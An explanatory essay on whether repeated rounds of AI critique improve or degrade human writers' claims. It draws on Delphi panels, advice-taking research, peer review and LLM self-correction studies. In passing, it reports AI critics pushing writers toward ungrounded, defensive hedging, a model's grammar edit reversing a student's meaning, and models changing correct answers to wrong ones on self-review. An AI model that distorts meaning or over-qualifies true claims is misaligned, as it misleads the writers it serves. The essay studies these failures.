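# What happens to human positions under repeated rounds of AI critique

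## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who write with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often paste in a draft, ask what is wrong with it, revise, and ask again. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about a tenth of all messages in a sample of conversations were requests to edit or critique text the user had supplied. A round is one critique followed by one chance to revise. Another round takes only a minute or two, so a writer can easily go through several in an afternoon. It is less clear how repeated rounds affect the claims in the draft. The claims may become more accurate, but correct ones may also be dropped, or qualified so heavily that a reader can hardly tell what the writer thinks.

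Mara, an invented columnist, is writing about money and happiness. Her draft contains the sentence "Happiness stops rising once you earn about $75,000 a year." Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton published that figure in 2010, based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected 1.7 million reports of momentary happiness from the phones of employed American adults, found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that average happiness keeps rising far beyond $75,000, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income. They found a levelling-off only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, so Mara's sentence is false as a claim about people in general.

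In the first round, the model's critique is that later data contradict the plateau. Mara looks it up, agrees, and correctly writes, "On average, more money goes with more happiness, well past $75,000 a year."

The second list of objections is longer, and she works them all into a sentence that still contains the true claim but makes it hard to find: "While happiness is hard to define and people may misjudge their own moods, some research on employed Americans suggests that, at least in certain settings, more money may on average go with more happiness past $75,000 a year, though future studies could change the picture."

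In the third round, the model's critique is that the link is weak, which is correct. The correlation in Killingsworth's data is 0.09, and median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. This is a good reason to write "slightly more happiness". But Mara, who is tired of the sentence by now, writes "Research has not shown that happiness rises with income past $75,000", which is false and close to her original position.

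Over three rounds, Mara corrected her claim, then buried it, then dropped it, and the second of the four versions was the best. Refusing to change anything in the first round would have kept an error, while refusing in the third would have kept a true claim. We therefore learn very little from counting how often writers give way to a critic unless we also check who was right.

### Text, belief and truth

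The drafts show how Mara's wording changed, but not what she believes or how money and happiness are related. Here, a position means a claim a person holds and how confident they are in it. Mara's position may have hardly changed in the third round. She might still be 90 percent sure that richer people are happier on average, and have changed the sentence only to stop the objections.

An AI edit can change the position a text expresses without changing the writer's own position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model instructed to correct the grammar produced "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The student took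 no part in the editing, so it cannot have changed what the student thought about the cars.

A writer's belief in a claim can change without any change to the text. Suppose Mara reads the second list of objections and leaves her sentence unchanged, but goes from 90 percent sure of it to 60. Comparing the two drafts would not reveal that change.

The truth can also change, though usually slowly. *Money and happiness* (Oishi, Cha and colleagues, 2022) found that the correlation between income and happiness in the United States has grown since 1972. If a columnist described the strength of that link accurately in 1972 and reprinted the sentence decades later, the claim would be less accurate even though neither the text nor the columnist's belief had changed. Far more often, the truth stays the same and the evidence about it changes, as it did between Kahneman's 2010 paper and the joint paper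 of 2023. Researchers have no direct access to the truth either, so they score claims against a stand-in, such as an answer key or the agreed view of experts, and their results are only as good as that stand-in.

### When a hedge is an improvement

A hedge is any wording that makes a claim weaker or narrower, whether or not the evidence calls for it. It improves a text when it makes the claim match the evidence, and harms the text when it makes the claim weaker than the evidence supports.

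The history of the $75,000 figure contains a good example of a warranted caveat. Gallup had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and people with high incomes averaged 89 percent of a perfect score on the positive ones. When nearly everyone answers yes, the questions can't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and his co-authors concluded that the survey had in effect measured unhappiness, and that Kahneman and Deaton should have claimed a plateau only for unhappy people. There is a specific reason for everything this narrower claim leaves out. The three authors add another warranted caveat, that words like "gain" in their paper describe associations between income and happiness across people. Mara would have needed that caveat if she had written that a raise will make you happier. She wrote "goes with," which already describes an association, so a careful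 reader doesn't need the caveat.

But a narrowing is also a claim and can be wrong. The 2023 paper took its income threshold from the older study, adjusted it for inflation to about $100,000, split the data there and compared the slopes on either side. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold and found that a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line, even for the unhappiest people. If Arslan is right, a writer who adds "except among the least happy fifth" sounds careful but has attached a doubtful exception to a well-supported rule.

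A sentence's cautious tone is thus a poor guide to whether the caution is warranted. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary caution, which points to a limit in the evidence, from defensive qualification, which points to no such limit and only makes the claim harder to fault. In Mara's second revision, the words "employed Americans" reflect a limit in the evidence, because Killingsworth sampled nobody else, but "in certain settings" does not.

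An ungrounded qualification is a restriction or doubt that nothing in the material available to the reviser supports. It may still be warranted, since a model that sees one paragraph of a paper might guess at a weakness that the rest of the paper bears out. Liao and colleagues also distinguish two ways of backing away from a claim. A claim is softened when it survives in a weaker or narrower form, as in Mara's second revision. It is retracted when the reviser states that, as first written, it does not hold or has not been shown. Mara's third revision mistakenly retracts the claim.

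Whether a whole draft is hedged the right amount depends on its calibration, the match between the writer's stated confidence and how often she is right. Suppose Mara's essay makes ten factual claims, each with 95 percent confidence, and eight are true. She is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If a round of critique lowers her confidence to 80 percent on every claim, she is perfectly calibrated, although she has no better idea than before which two are false. If the next round lowers it to 60 percent, she is underconfident by 20 points, a larger error than the one she started with.

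Forecasters often score such judgements with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Mara scores about 0.18 if she gives every claim 95 percent, 0.16 at 80 percent and 0.20 at 60 percent. Lowering her confidence in every claim equally therefore helps only a little, and lowering it too far leaves her with a worse score than she started with. Nearly all of a critic's value comes from helping her tell the true claims from the false ones. If she had stayed at 95 percent on the eight true claims and dropped to 20 percent on the two false ones, she would have scored 0.01.

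Some experiments use a rougher measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) asks participants to estimate how many of their answers were right and compares the estimate with the actual number. Someone who estimates eight out of ten and got eight right scores perfectly, even if the two answers they doubted were both correct.

### Harm and recovery, counted on ten claims

Apart from any effect on confidence, a round can change which answers are correct. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that a round turns into wrong ones. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a round turns into correct ones. Because the two rates have different denominators, comparing them is not enough to tell whether a round increased the number of correct answers.

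Suppose a round with a certain critic has a harm rate of one quarter and a recovery rate of one half, which sounds favorable. Mara brings her ten claims, eight of them right, and a less well-informed colleague brings ten, four of them right.

| | Right before | Right ones turned wrong | Wrong ones corrected | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Her colleague | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

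The colleague gains two correct claims and Mara loses one, with the same critic and the same rates, because Mara started with more correct claims to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. So we can't call a critic helpful or harmful without knowing how good the original drafts were, and later rounds may harm a writer whom early rounds helped. If the two rates stay constant, we can calculate where accuracy settles after many rounds.

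These rates suit questions with definite answers better than they suit prose. If Mara deletes a true claim without denying it, her draft loses information but contains no new error. If she buries the claim in hedges, a strict count still marks it correct. An experiment could report a harm rate of zero even if every text became unreadable, so researchers also need to record hedging separately.

The harm rate also depends on both how good the advice was and how people responded to it. People who follow every piece of advice will have a low harm rate if the advice is nearly always correct, but they would do badly with a worse adviser. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates the two factors by looking only at cases where either the person or the adviser is right and the other is wrong. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep their answer or give in, while a person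 who starts out wrong and gets right advice can accept the correction or refuse it.

### Which experiments bear on the question

An ideal experiment would take many writers like Mara through several rounds of critique, record the draft and the writer's confidence after each round, and check each claim against a known answer. The designs researchers use capture parts of this.

The cheapest design has no human participants. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, gave language models questions with known answers, including mathematics and programming problems, then asked them again for five rounds. They estimated the chance that a model keeps a correct answer (one minus the harm rate) and the chance that it corrects a wrong one (the recovery rate). No other design yields both rates so cleanly over so many rounds. But the model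 has no outside critic, and it works in each round from its previous answer alone, whereas Mara remembers every objection she has read. The answers are also either right or wrong, so the design can't show a position being buried in qualifications.

Liao and colleagues had models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, in some conditions over three rounds of review and revision, and tracked whether each original claim remained and in what form. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays that came with an expert's comments and the student's own second draft, so they could compare the model's revision with the student's response to the same advice. Both studies follow changes in the text closely, but they can't show what the original writers would have come to believe, because the writers took no part in the models' revisions. A checker can compare a claim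 in a paper with the paper's own results, but there is no answer key for an essay question such as whether America is ready for self-driving cars.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a person is again the writer. Participants draft an email of the kind used in English-language tests, the AI only comments, and the participants decide what to change. The researchers varied the model's manner, including by instructing it to be warm and avoid direct disagreement. This design is the closest of these to Mara's situation, but the researchers measured the quality of the text and the amount of revision, and an email can be well written without containing any disputed fact.

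Experimenters who want to measure whether people are right or wrong usually have them answer questions instead of writing prose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources, when they could keep or change their first answer. Sorting the answers by whether they were right before and after gives a harm rate and a recovery rate for people. However, the study covers only one round, and the AI offers a rival answer rather than a list of faults.

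In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the AI, and at the end. Most studies of persuasion measure agreement only at the start and the end, so they would record little change in someone who fell from 80 to 40 after the first message and then climbed back to 75. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures opinion before and after the conversation and compares the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, to avoid mistaking ordinary drift for the effect of the AI.

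A person who changes position can become more accurate or less. Moore and colleagues use statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", which have no answer key, and assign the AI to argue against whichever side the person starts on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses questions with known answers and has the assistant argue for true answers in some conversations and false ones in others, so a change of mind can be scored as a gain or loss in accuracy. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* uses three-round conversations about economic misconceptions, with the consensus of academic economists as the benchmark. The model itself determines what that consensus is, which makes it a weaker standard than an answer key. In all these conversations the AI argues for a conclusion, whereas Mara's critic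 had none to argue for and would have found fault with the opposite sentence if she had written that.

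## How people revised their views in rounds before AI: panels, advisers and peer review

Long before language models, researchers asked people a question, showed them something that might change their answer, and asked again. These experiments show who changes their answer, how far, and whether the new answer is better. Most of them used questions with numerical answers, so they can't show how the wording of a sentence like Mara's changes. We have to turn to studies of peer review for that.

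### The Delphi method

In the 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed what became known as the Delphi method, a way to question a panel without letting its members talk to each other. A facilitator sends every panellist the same question, for instance how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, and they answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the bounds of the middle half of the answers), and asks for new estimates. The median of the last round is the panel's answer. Anonymity keeps the loudest or most senior member from dominating, and because the result is a median, nobody has to pretend to agree with it.

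*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of trials in which students, mostly from UCLA, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. After one round of feedback, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80, so 64 percent of the changes were improvements.

Averaging people's guesses removes a good deal of error even without feedback, so a Delphi panel is best compared with a plain average of guesses from people who never see each other's answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the studies that made this comparison. Delphi was more accurate in twelve, less accurate in two and level in two. Compared with groups that met and talked, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and level in two. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups,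 Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) again found Delphi more accurate than a plain average, although the participants preferred talking in person. Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory panels often differ from Delphi as its inventors meant it, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get, and they think a properly run panel might do better.

### Who moves, and why agreement is not accuracy

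Dalkey divided panellists into "holdouts", who kept their first estimate, and "swingers", who changed it. The further someone's estimate was from the median, the more likely they were to change it. The holdouts' first estimates also tended to be more accurate than the swingers', and that difference alone can improve a panel's answer.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four panellists estimate 100, 120, 200 and 220, which averages 160. The first two keep their estimates and the other two move to 160. The average falls to 135, which is closer to the truth, although nobody has learned anything about the question. If the true answer were 210, the same moves would take the average from 50 too low to 75 too low. In both cases the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 120 to 60, so growing agreement alone doesn't show whether the average has become more accurate.

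Dalkey's panels were usually in the first situation, but their agreement still grew faster than their accuracy. For the same spread of answers, the typical error was larger in the second round than in the first. Estimates did move towards the truth by more than the arithmetic of holdouts and swingers can explain, so people must have used some knowledge in the second round that they had not used in the first. But how far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth.

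Some of the change in people's views may have little to do with the feedback. Fish and colleagues (2020) collected the reasons that panellists in three Delphi surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common reason, at 23 percent, was having had time to reflect. Another 21 percent came from imagining someone else's point of view, which the panellists mostly attributed to seeing other people's scores. Similarly, when a draft improves after a critique, part of the improvement may come from the writer rereading it.

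People may change an estimate without changing their minds. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Rowe and Wright's review, mentions a study in which panellists altered their estimates to conform to the group, with little increase in real agreement. Mara similarly rewrote her sentence to stop the objections. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that anonymity doesn't remove this pressure. A visible consensus still sways people, and a panellist's confidence may reflect status rather than expertise.

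People often keep their answers when a majority disagrees with them. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. The participants then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, always two to one against their own, and could revise. At most, just over one answer in ten changed. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so the round brought no overall gain. Because most people had been right at first on eight of the ten questions, this balance implies that the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) was higher than the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong). Bolger and colleagues point out that real Delphi surveys usually produce more movement, perhaps because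 a yes-or-no question doesn't allow a partial change.

### When a panel stops

A facilitator has to decide when to stop asking. One common rule, which Bolger and colleagues describe, is to continue until the answers change little or not at all. Another is to stop when the panel meets a criterion for consensus set in advance. The facilitator can also fix the number of rounds. In practice, panellists may lose interest if agreement takes too long, according to *The Delphi method* in the forecasting textbook OTexts.

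People convene a panel because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell which round's answer is best. All of these rules stop the panel when its answers are stable, when its members agree or when time runs out, and members can agree on a stable answer that is wrong.

A little evidence suggests that extra rounds can make answers less accurate. In one of Dalkey's experiments, panels went through four rounds, with the panellists' reasons circulating alongside the numbers. The answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group, so Dalkey could not tell whether the reasons caused the decline. A second experiment had a comparison group, and circulating the reasons produced no gain in accuracy. This counts against the idea that written objections help more than numbers alone, but the reasons came from students who were guessing,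 and a critic that has read the relevant studies could offer better ones.

Dalkey also describes an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast economic indices. Two groups had already been through Delphi rounds and two had worked in their own way. All four then discussed a few of the forecasts face to face. The discussion made the forecasts worse in seven of nine cases for the Delphi groups and better in six of nine for the others. The numbers are tiny, but they fit a pattern Dalkey found in the much larger set of almanac questions. A panel's first answer tended to improve if it was far off, but if it was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round when the first answer was probably good. A facilitator might judge this from how closely the panellists agreed before any feedback and how competent they rated themselves.

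### How far people move towards one adviser

A writer with a language model has one critic rather than a panel, so experiments with a single adviser come closer to Mara's situation. The participant, whom researchers call the judge, gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

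The weight a judge gives to advice can be measured by how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who settles halfway scores 0.5, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), the judge thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the judge then settles on 1885, the judge has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, which is a weight of 0.27.

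The average weight was the same in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students dated fifteen historical events and earned a small bonus for each estimate that was more accurate than average. On average, 28 of the 30 gave the advice less than half the weight. The advice came from other students and was overall about as good as their own guesses, so averaging the two would have been sensible. In the example, the canal opened in 1869 and the judge's first guess was 36 years off. Moving to 1885 cuts the error to 16 years, but averaging the two guesses gives the middle of 1867, which is less than two years off.

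The example favors averaging because the judge guessed too late and the adviser too early. If the adviser had said 1925, the halfway point would have been 1915, further from the truth than the judge's own guess. To estimate how much judges usually lose by discounting advice, suppose the two people's errors are independent, equally large on average, and no more likely to be too high than too low. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error of the final estimate is that of the first estimate multiplied by (1 − w)² + w². A weight of 0.5 cuts the expected squared error by half, and a weight of 0.27 cuts it by 39 percent, about four fifths of the available benefit.

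That is a small price, but it grows with the number of advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers as good as the judge, equal weights would cut the squared error by 89 percent. A judge who gave all eight a combined weight of 0.27 would cut it by only 46 percent. (Eight objections from one model are another matter, because they don't come from eight independent sources.)

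The typical weight is slightly higher in larger collections of studies. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37 percent of the way toward the advice when they had no particular reason to think it good or bad, and 48 percent when the description of the adviser suggested good advice (an expert, for example). Surprisingly, they still moved 32 percent when the description suggested poor advice (a novice, for example), only 16 percentage points less. So besides giving good advice too little weight, people may give bad advice too much.

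In *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help outright. The experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer read as a wish to share responsibility when an error would be serious. If they are right, people move towards an adviser partly for reasons unrelated to whether the adviser is correct.

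Averages like 0.27 or 37 percent also hide how differently people respond. An average of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves a little or from one in which most people don't move at all. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies into declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

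Researchers still disagree about why people favour their own estimates. Yaniv attributes it to judges knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. This fits two findings in the same paper, that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more and that everyone gave less weight to advice far from their own view. But *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this account against the rival idea that people think they are better than others, and found that neither explained the results adequately. If Yaniv is right, a critic that explains its reasons should meet less resistance than an adviser who only names a year.

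Discounting advice may not be a mistake in ordinary life. Advisers in a laboratory usually have no motive to mislead, and *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, acknowledges that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice. But it points out that they bring habits from a world where trusting people too readily can go very badly.

### Whether criticism entrenches people

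A person who gives advice a weight of 0.27 has still moved towards it. Entrenchment would show up as a negative weight, meaning that the final estimate was further from the advice than the first estimate was. Negative weights can't have been common in Yaniv's study, because more than 95 percent of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. But few people are attached to their estimate of a date for the Suez Canal, whereas the worry about entrenchment comes from research on political beliefs.

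In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found fault mainly with the study it disliked and reported that its view had grown stronger, an effect psychologists call attitude polarisation. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants reported their own attitude change and because they read evidence on both sides, whereas someone who reads a list of objections to their own claim sees only one side.

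*The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) explains a related but stronger idea. If the backfire effect is real, correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who had read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there.

The backfire effect did not hold up as a general rule. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues and found none that backfired. The science blog The NESS puts the number of participants at 10,100. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood and Porter said that people across the political spectrum had generally moved at least some of the way towards the facts. They did not deny that people reason in favour of their own side, and their participants were especially glad to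 accept a correction that embarrassed the other party. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists fifteen studies that failed to find the effect, including one by Nyhan and colleagues.

So there is little reason to expect that a correct objection to a factual claim will usually make writers more attached to the error. They are more likely to change their view too little. But these studies mostly gave people a single correction, and writers may be less patient by the fifth list of objections.

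### What peer review adds to a paper

Scientists have long revised their papers in rounds through peer review. Reviewers list faults, the authors revise, and the editor may send the paper out for review again. Rowe and Wright's review of Delphi went through three rounds of revision before the journal accepted it, according to the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*. Some journals also publish the submitted manuscripts, so researchers can check how peer review changes the wording.

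*Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared 446 reports of randomised medical trials with the versions first submitted. The reports appeared in 2015 in *BMJ Open* and 27 journals published by BioMed Central. Software counted the sentences in each discussion section that admitted a limitation of the study, such as "we followed patients for only six months". It also counted hedges from a list of 190 words and phrases, weighting them from 1 for a weak hedge such as "largely" to 5 for a strong one such as "may".

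| Average per discussion section | Submitted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences admitting a limitation | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Weighted hedging score per 100 words | 7.07 | 7.30 |

The number of limitation sentences rose by 56 percent, while hedging hardly changed, with less than one extra hedge in a 1,000-word discussion. When the researchers adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' English, the estimated rise in limitation sentences fell from 1.39 to 0.62, with a margin of error that included zero. But the researchers compared each paper with its own earlier version, so differences between journals can't explain the rise in this sample, though they may help explain why it was larger in some journals than others.

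Average hedging stayed steady, but it rose in some papers and fell in others. Keserlioglu and colleagues read the reviews for the two papers whose hedging changed most. One paper's hedging score rose from 3.33 to 5.00, and the other's fell from 6.85 to 4.30. Reviewers had asked authors to tone down some statements and make others less speculative. Two papers can't show how common each request is, but if reviewers often make both, the effects would largely cancel out in the average.

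The software could detect sentences about limitations, but it could not assess whether a limitation was real or mattered to the result. The best evidence that many of the added limitations were warranted is therefore indirect. Before review, 202 of the 446 manuscripts mentioned no limitations, and it is hard to believe that all 202 trials had none. Review led to at least one being added in 63 of these, and the increase was largest among papers that had started with few or none. Reviewers thus seem to have filled gaps more than they added caveats to papers that already had plenty.

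Earlier research reached similar conclusions. When Richard Horton surveyed contributors to ten papers in *The Lancet*, they often admitted to important weaknesses that they had left out of the published article. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Steven Goodman and colleagues that compared manuscripts before and after review at *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Of 34 aspects of quality, the discussion of limitations was the weakest at submission and among those that improved most.

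Keserlioglu and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that went without review over the same months, so researchers might have added some of the sentences about limitations anyway. A true statement of a limitation can also be useless to a reader. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* advises authors to explain which way a weakness is likely to bias the result and by how much. "Our study has several limitations" and "Patients knew which treatment they were getting, which probably made the drug look better than it is" both acknowledge limitations, but only the second gives the likely direction of the bias.

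### A critic that never tires

These studies suggest that people's habit of discounting advice protects them from a mistaken critic in a single round, but much less over several, which matters when a writer can consult the critic without limit. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w in each of n rounds moves 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ of the original distance toward it. If the judge with the Suez Canal question hears "1830" again in every round and each time moves 27 percent of the remaining way, the judge will have moved about 61 percent of the original distance after three rounds.

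| Round | Judge's estimate | Years from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1905 | 36 |
| 1 | 1885 | 16 |
| 2 | 1870 | 1 |
| 3 | 1859 | 10 |
| 4 | 1851 | 18 |
| 5 | 1846 | 23 |

The judge was nearly right after two rounds but had no way to know that. The judge has now moved 79 percent of the way, much further than almost anyone would have moved in one step, even though the adviser has offered no new evidence since the first round.

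Yaniv's participants saw each piece of advice only once, so the constant weight is an assumption. The other findings suggest the weight could rise or fall over repeated rounds. People give more weight to advice that is close to their own view, so the judge might weight the advice more heavily as the gap narrows. But Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The judge might therefore ignore a critic's correct objections after it has raised a few silly ones.

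The judge in this example can never be pushed past 1830, and a Delphi panel has a median to settle around. Mara's critic would have objected to the opposite claim too, so there may be no version of her sentence that ends the objections. If she continues until her answers stop changing, she could keep revising indefinitely. Human panels and reviews end because people lose interest or an editor makes a decision, but Mara has to decide for herself when to stop.

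She may also be most tempted to keep consulting the critic when it is least clear that she should. In *Seeking advice*, participants could look at as many other estimates as they liked, and they looked at more when the advice was far from their own view. Harvey and Fischer's experienced judges relied on advisers most when the stakes were highest. If the critic repeats itself, more consultation may make her surer without making her more accurate. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people place some confidence in agreement even when the opinions were not independent.

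Evidence from peer review suggests that the first round of AI critique will improve a draft's wording the most, because that is when a draft with no stated limitations gets some. The effect of later rounds on the wording should depend on what the critic looks for. Human reviewers sometimes told authors to hedge less, but a writer who asks only what is overstated is unlikely to get that advice.

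## Language models that revise their own answers in rounds

A language model can write an answer, criticise it and revise it on its own. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times and check each result against an answer key, so they know much more about repeated rounds for models than for people. Their results support a simple formula for the accuracy a model eventually reaches if the rounds continue.

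### Early gains and early losses

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it and then revised it, for up to four rounds. Each model could see all its earlier drafts and feedback. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. One task was to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first drafts contained 29 percent of the concepts on average, and the next three contained 40, 47 and 50 percent, so each round added less than the one before.

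Revision barely improved answers to arithmetic word problems, unlike those on the other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and in 94 percent of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review and redo their answers without outside information about which ones were right, and found that reasoning could even get worse. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

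| Percent correct | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 lost nearly half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA when asked to reconsider its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test's wrong options often look relevant, so the request may push the model towards one of them. When they stopped the revision as soon as an answer matched the key, accuracy rose to 89.7 percent. Some earlier papers had reported gains from this kind of set-up, but it prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. It also requires the answer key, and anyone who has that doesn't need the model's answers.

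Both papers can be right, because their tasks differ. A model can check whether a text mentions a dog by rereading it, but finding a mistake in its own reasoning takes the same ability that failed the first time. Several tasks in *Self-Refine*, such as writing a reply in a conversation, also had no single right answer that a revision could replace with a wrong one.

Part of the gain in *Self-Refine* came from a first prompt that did not clearly tell the model to use all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first drafts contained 82 percent of them, more than the 67 percent that ChatGPT had reached after its rounds of revision. Revising these drafts with the original feedback prompt lowered the figure to 75 percent. A critique can seem to improve a draft when it only supplies instructions the writer should have had at the start.

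The wording of the request for critique also matters. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which presumes that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo was given a neutral instruction to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds of checking, it answered just one fewer question correctly on each test, in samples of 200.

### Where accuracy settles

To see what happens over many rounds, we need only the harm rate h and the recovery rate r. Let a(t) be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. In the next round, a share 1 − h of the right answers stay right, and a share r of the wrong answers become right:

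a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − h) + (1 − a(t))r

Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens when ah = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives a* = r/(r + h). If we subtract a* from both sides of the formula, we get:

a(t+1) − a* = (1 − h − r)(a(t) − a*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − h − r. If h and r stay the same, that distance shrinks towards zero from any starting point, and it shrinks faster the closer 1 − h − r is to zero. (The only exceptions are a round that never changes an answer and a round that flips every answer.)

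The end point a* is also the break-even accuracy, so another round helps a writer whose accuracy is below it and harms one whose accuracy is above it. Dalkey saw something similar in his Delphi panels, where feedback tended to improve poor first answers and make very good ones worse.

Earlier, Mara and a colleague each brought ten claims to a critic with a harm rate of one quarter and a recovery rate of one half. Their break-even accuracy is two thirds. Over three rounds, Mara's accuracy would go from 80 percent to 70, 67.5 and 66.9, and her colleague's from 40 percent to 60, 65 and 66.3. After the third round, their accuracy depends almost entirely on the two rates rather than on what they knew at the start.

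Answers can keep changing while the score stays steady. When accuracy holds at two thirds, each round still turns one answer in six from right to wrong and another sixth from wrong to right. If Mara tracked her accuracy, she would see no change, even though a third of her claims switched between right and wrong every round.

Yang and colleagues derived this formula and tested it on eight datasets and eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They call 1 − h the confidence level and r the critique score. They measured both in a single round, used them to predict the following rounds, and compared the predictions with the actual results over five rounds. The predicted and actual curves were close, though the researchers judged this mainly by plotting them.

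Yang and colleagues also tested the surprising claim that the starting point doesn't affect final accuracy. They gave Llama3-8B first answers that were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent correct, and accuracy always ended at about the same value. They call a* an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it. When the first answers were all correct, accuracy fell to a*.

The formula also explains why an answer key made such a difference in Huang and colleagues' experiment. If the model never revises a right answer, h is zero and a* is 100 percent, however rarely it fixes a wrong one.

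Yang and colleagues' models had no critic, so the results show only how a model's answers drift when it reconsiders them. The rates could be very different with a good critic.

### One round with 29 models

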